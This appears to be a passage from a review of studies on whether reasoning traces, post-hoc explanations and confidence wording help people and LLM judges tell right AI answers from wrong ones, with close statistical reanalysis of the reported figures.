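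People's confidence in the answers was also a poor guide to which ones were right. With ordinary explanations, they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one about 59 to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time.

In a further test, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The corresponding score was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", a difference that could be due to chance. This is a reason to be cautious about long chains of thought, although the experiment did not include any.

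### Reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew some science and mathematics but probably could not solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

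The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. In the table, *d′* and *c* come from each group's average rates.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
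|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People rejected wrong answers at a rate 4 points higher with the trace than with the post-hoc explanation. Each rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The difference in *d′*, 0.13, is also well within its standard error of roughly 0.26. The results slightly favour the trace, but a repeat of the study could easily reverse the order.

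Only one of the study's two explanations was also a self-explanation. The trace was R1's raw working, while a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the post-hoc text and was asked to argue that the answer was correct. The two texts therefore differed in authorship and style as well as in when they were written.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are persuasive without being informative, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People were about equally accurate with the trace and the two-sided arguments (60.4% for both), and the trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points while barely changing acceptance of wrong ones. The paper also reports that traces and post-hoc explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong.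 But in its table, that share is highest with the answer alone (47.3%) and lower with the trace (41.9%) and the post-hoc explanation (43.9%).

The one advantage of the two-sided arguments was that people who saw them rejected the most wrong answers. If that result holds up in a larger study, two-sided arguments are the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would be harmful.

People rated the post-hoc explanations helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the traces, even though R1 produced only the traces while working out its answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right about 55.8% of all the answers they judged. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and were right about 66.7%. A confusing trace may therefore make readers more cautious, though they may also have rated it unhelpful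 because they already doubted the answer.

### Students who could do the maths

Explanations matter less to people who can check the answer for themselves. Zhu and colleagues tested 19 university students, who had passed a screening test, on 40 competition problems from MATH500, half of them shown with wrong answers. The students had up to four minutes per problem and could not use paper or a calculator. Each student judged eight problems from the answer alone and eight others from the answer and the model's explanation.

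The students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the explanation. Each figure covers only about 140 judgments, so the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. On the same problems, LLM judges that had to give a verdict immediately improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the explanation.

This contrast exaggerates how differently the students and the raters respond to explanations. Zhu and colleagues chose the problems so that the raters, judging immediately from the answer alone, were wrong on half of them, which largely fixed their starting accuracy near 50%. When the raters could reason before judging, the explanation raised their accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8%, a gain of about 6 points from a starting accuracy close to the students'.

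The students' overall accuracy also doesn't show how they did on the wrong answers, where extra mistakes could have cancelled out gains on the right ones.

### Which flaws do people miss?

People and models tend to overlook the same kind of flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) used chains of thought about moral situations, each based on a picture and a short text. They left some explanations intact, and in others they removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each of 800 people saw one explanation and reported whether it contained an error. Six models that can read images did the same.

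| Edit | People who reported an error | Models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

About 16% of people also reported an error in an intact explanation. A missing step is probably hard to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

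People who noticed a flaw agreed less with the model's verdict (3.30 out of 7 on average) than people who missed it (4.08). Those who missed it agreed about as much as people who had read an intact explanation (4.21). This doesn't prove that noticing the flaw changed anyone's mind, because people who already disagreed with the verdict may have read more critically. The verdict matched the benchmark's label only half the time, so agreeing with it less was not always an improvement.

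The way reasoning is presented can affect how well people find its flaws. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding errors in a plain chain of thought. They also mistook sound reasoning for flawed more often in the formats they preferred. All the original solutions reached the correct answer, so the experiment concerns errors in reasoning rather than wrong answers.

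In Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, students found faulty steps more often when an interactive layout displayed the solution. The two results are compatible because an interactive layout can make each step easier to inspect, whereas a plan adds more text to check against the steps.

### When can a language model stand in for a person?

Zhu and colleagues compared their machine raters with the students by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

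*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the raters and the students was 0.07 when the raters judged the answer alone without reasoning, 0.48 when they reasoned first, and 0.50 when they saw the explanation and gave an immediate verdict.

Much of that agreement arises because both groups were usually right. With explanations, the students were right 80.9% of the time and the raters 84.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 68.6% of the problems and both wrong on 2.9%, so they would agree on 71.5%. If chance agreement is one half, kappa would be 0.43, not far below the actual 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.47 for raters who reasoned about the answer alone and 0.07 for those who did not, almost exactly the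 reported figures.

So a rater about as accurate as the students is a reasonable substitute for estimating their average accuracy, but a poor guide to which wrong answers they would accept. The balanced score depends on which answers those are, because it groups wrong answers by whether the rater missed them at first.

LLM judges predict the general direction of people's response more reliably than its size. For both people and LLM judges, explanations usually increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, and missing steps are the hardest flaws to notice. The size of the effect depends on how much the reader already knows and on the instructions the judge receives. When Park and colleagues reworded a judge's instructions, its detection of missing steps rose from 31% to 79% with no increase in false alarms. A third version, which asked specifically about omissions, raised detection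 to 90%, but the judge then found fault with half the intact explanations.

People and machine raters may also respond differently to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that people could tell right answers from wrong ones better when an explanation's wording matched the model's actual confidence. They estimated this by taking responses to explanations of every style and selecting those where the wording happened to match the confidence. Zhu and colleagues found almost no benefit for machine raters when they made the least confident explanations sound uncertain. The two experiments used different models and questions, and Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of confidence, so the difference in results may not be due to whether the raters were people or machines.

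The choice of judge should therefore depend on which readers it is meant to represent. A judge that reasons before judging resembles Zhu and colleagues' students, who could work out many of the answers, but a very strong judge poorly represents readers who can't. When shown a reasoning trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 92% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to factual questions, while Palod and colleagues' participants rejected 46% of R1's wrong answers to exam problems. The questions differed, but nothing in the experiments with people suggests that ordinary readers become as sceptical as Claude when they see a model's reasoning.
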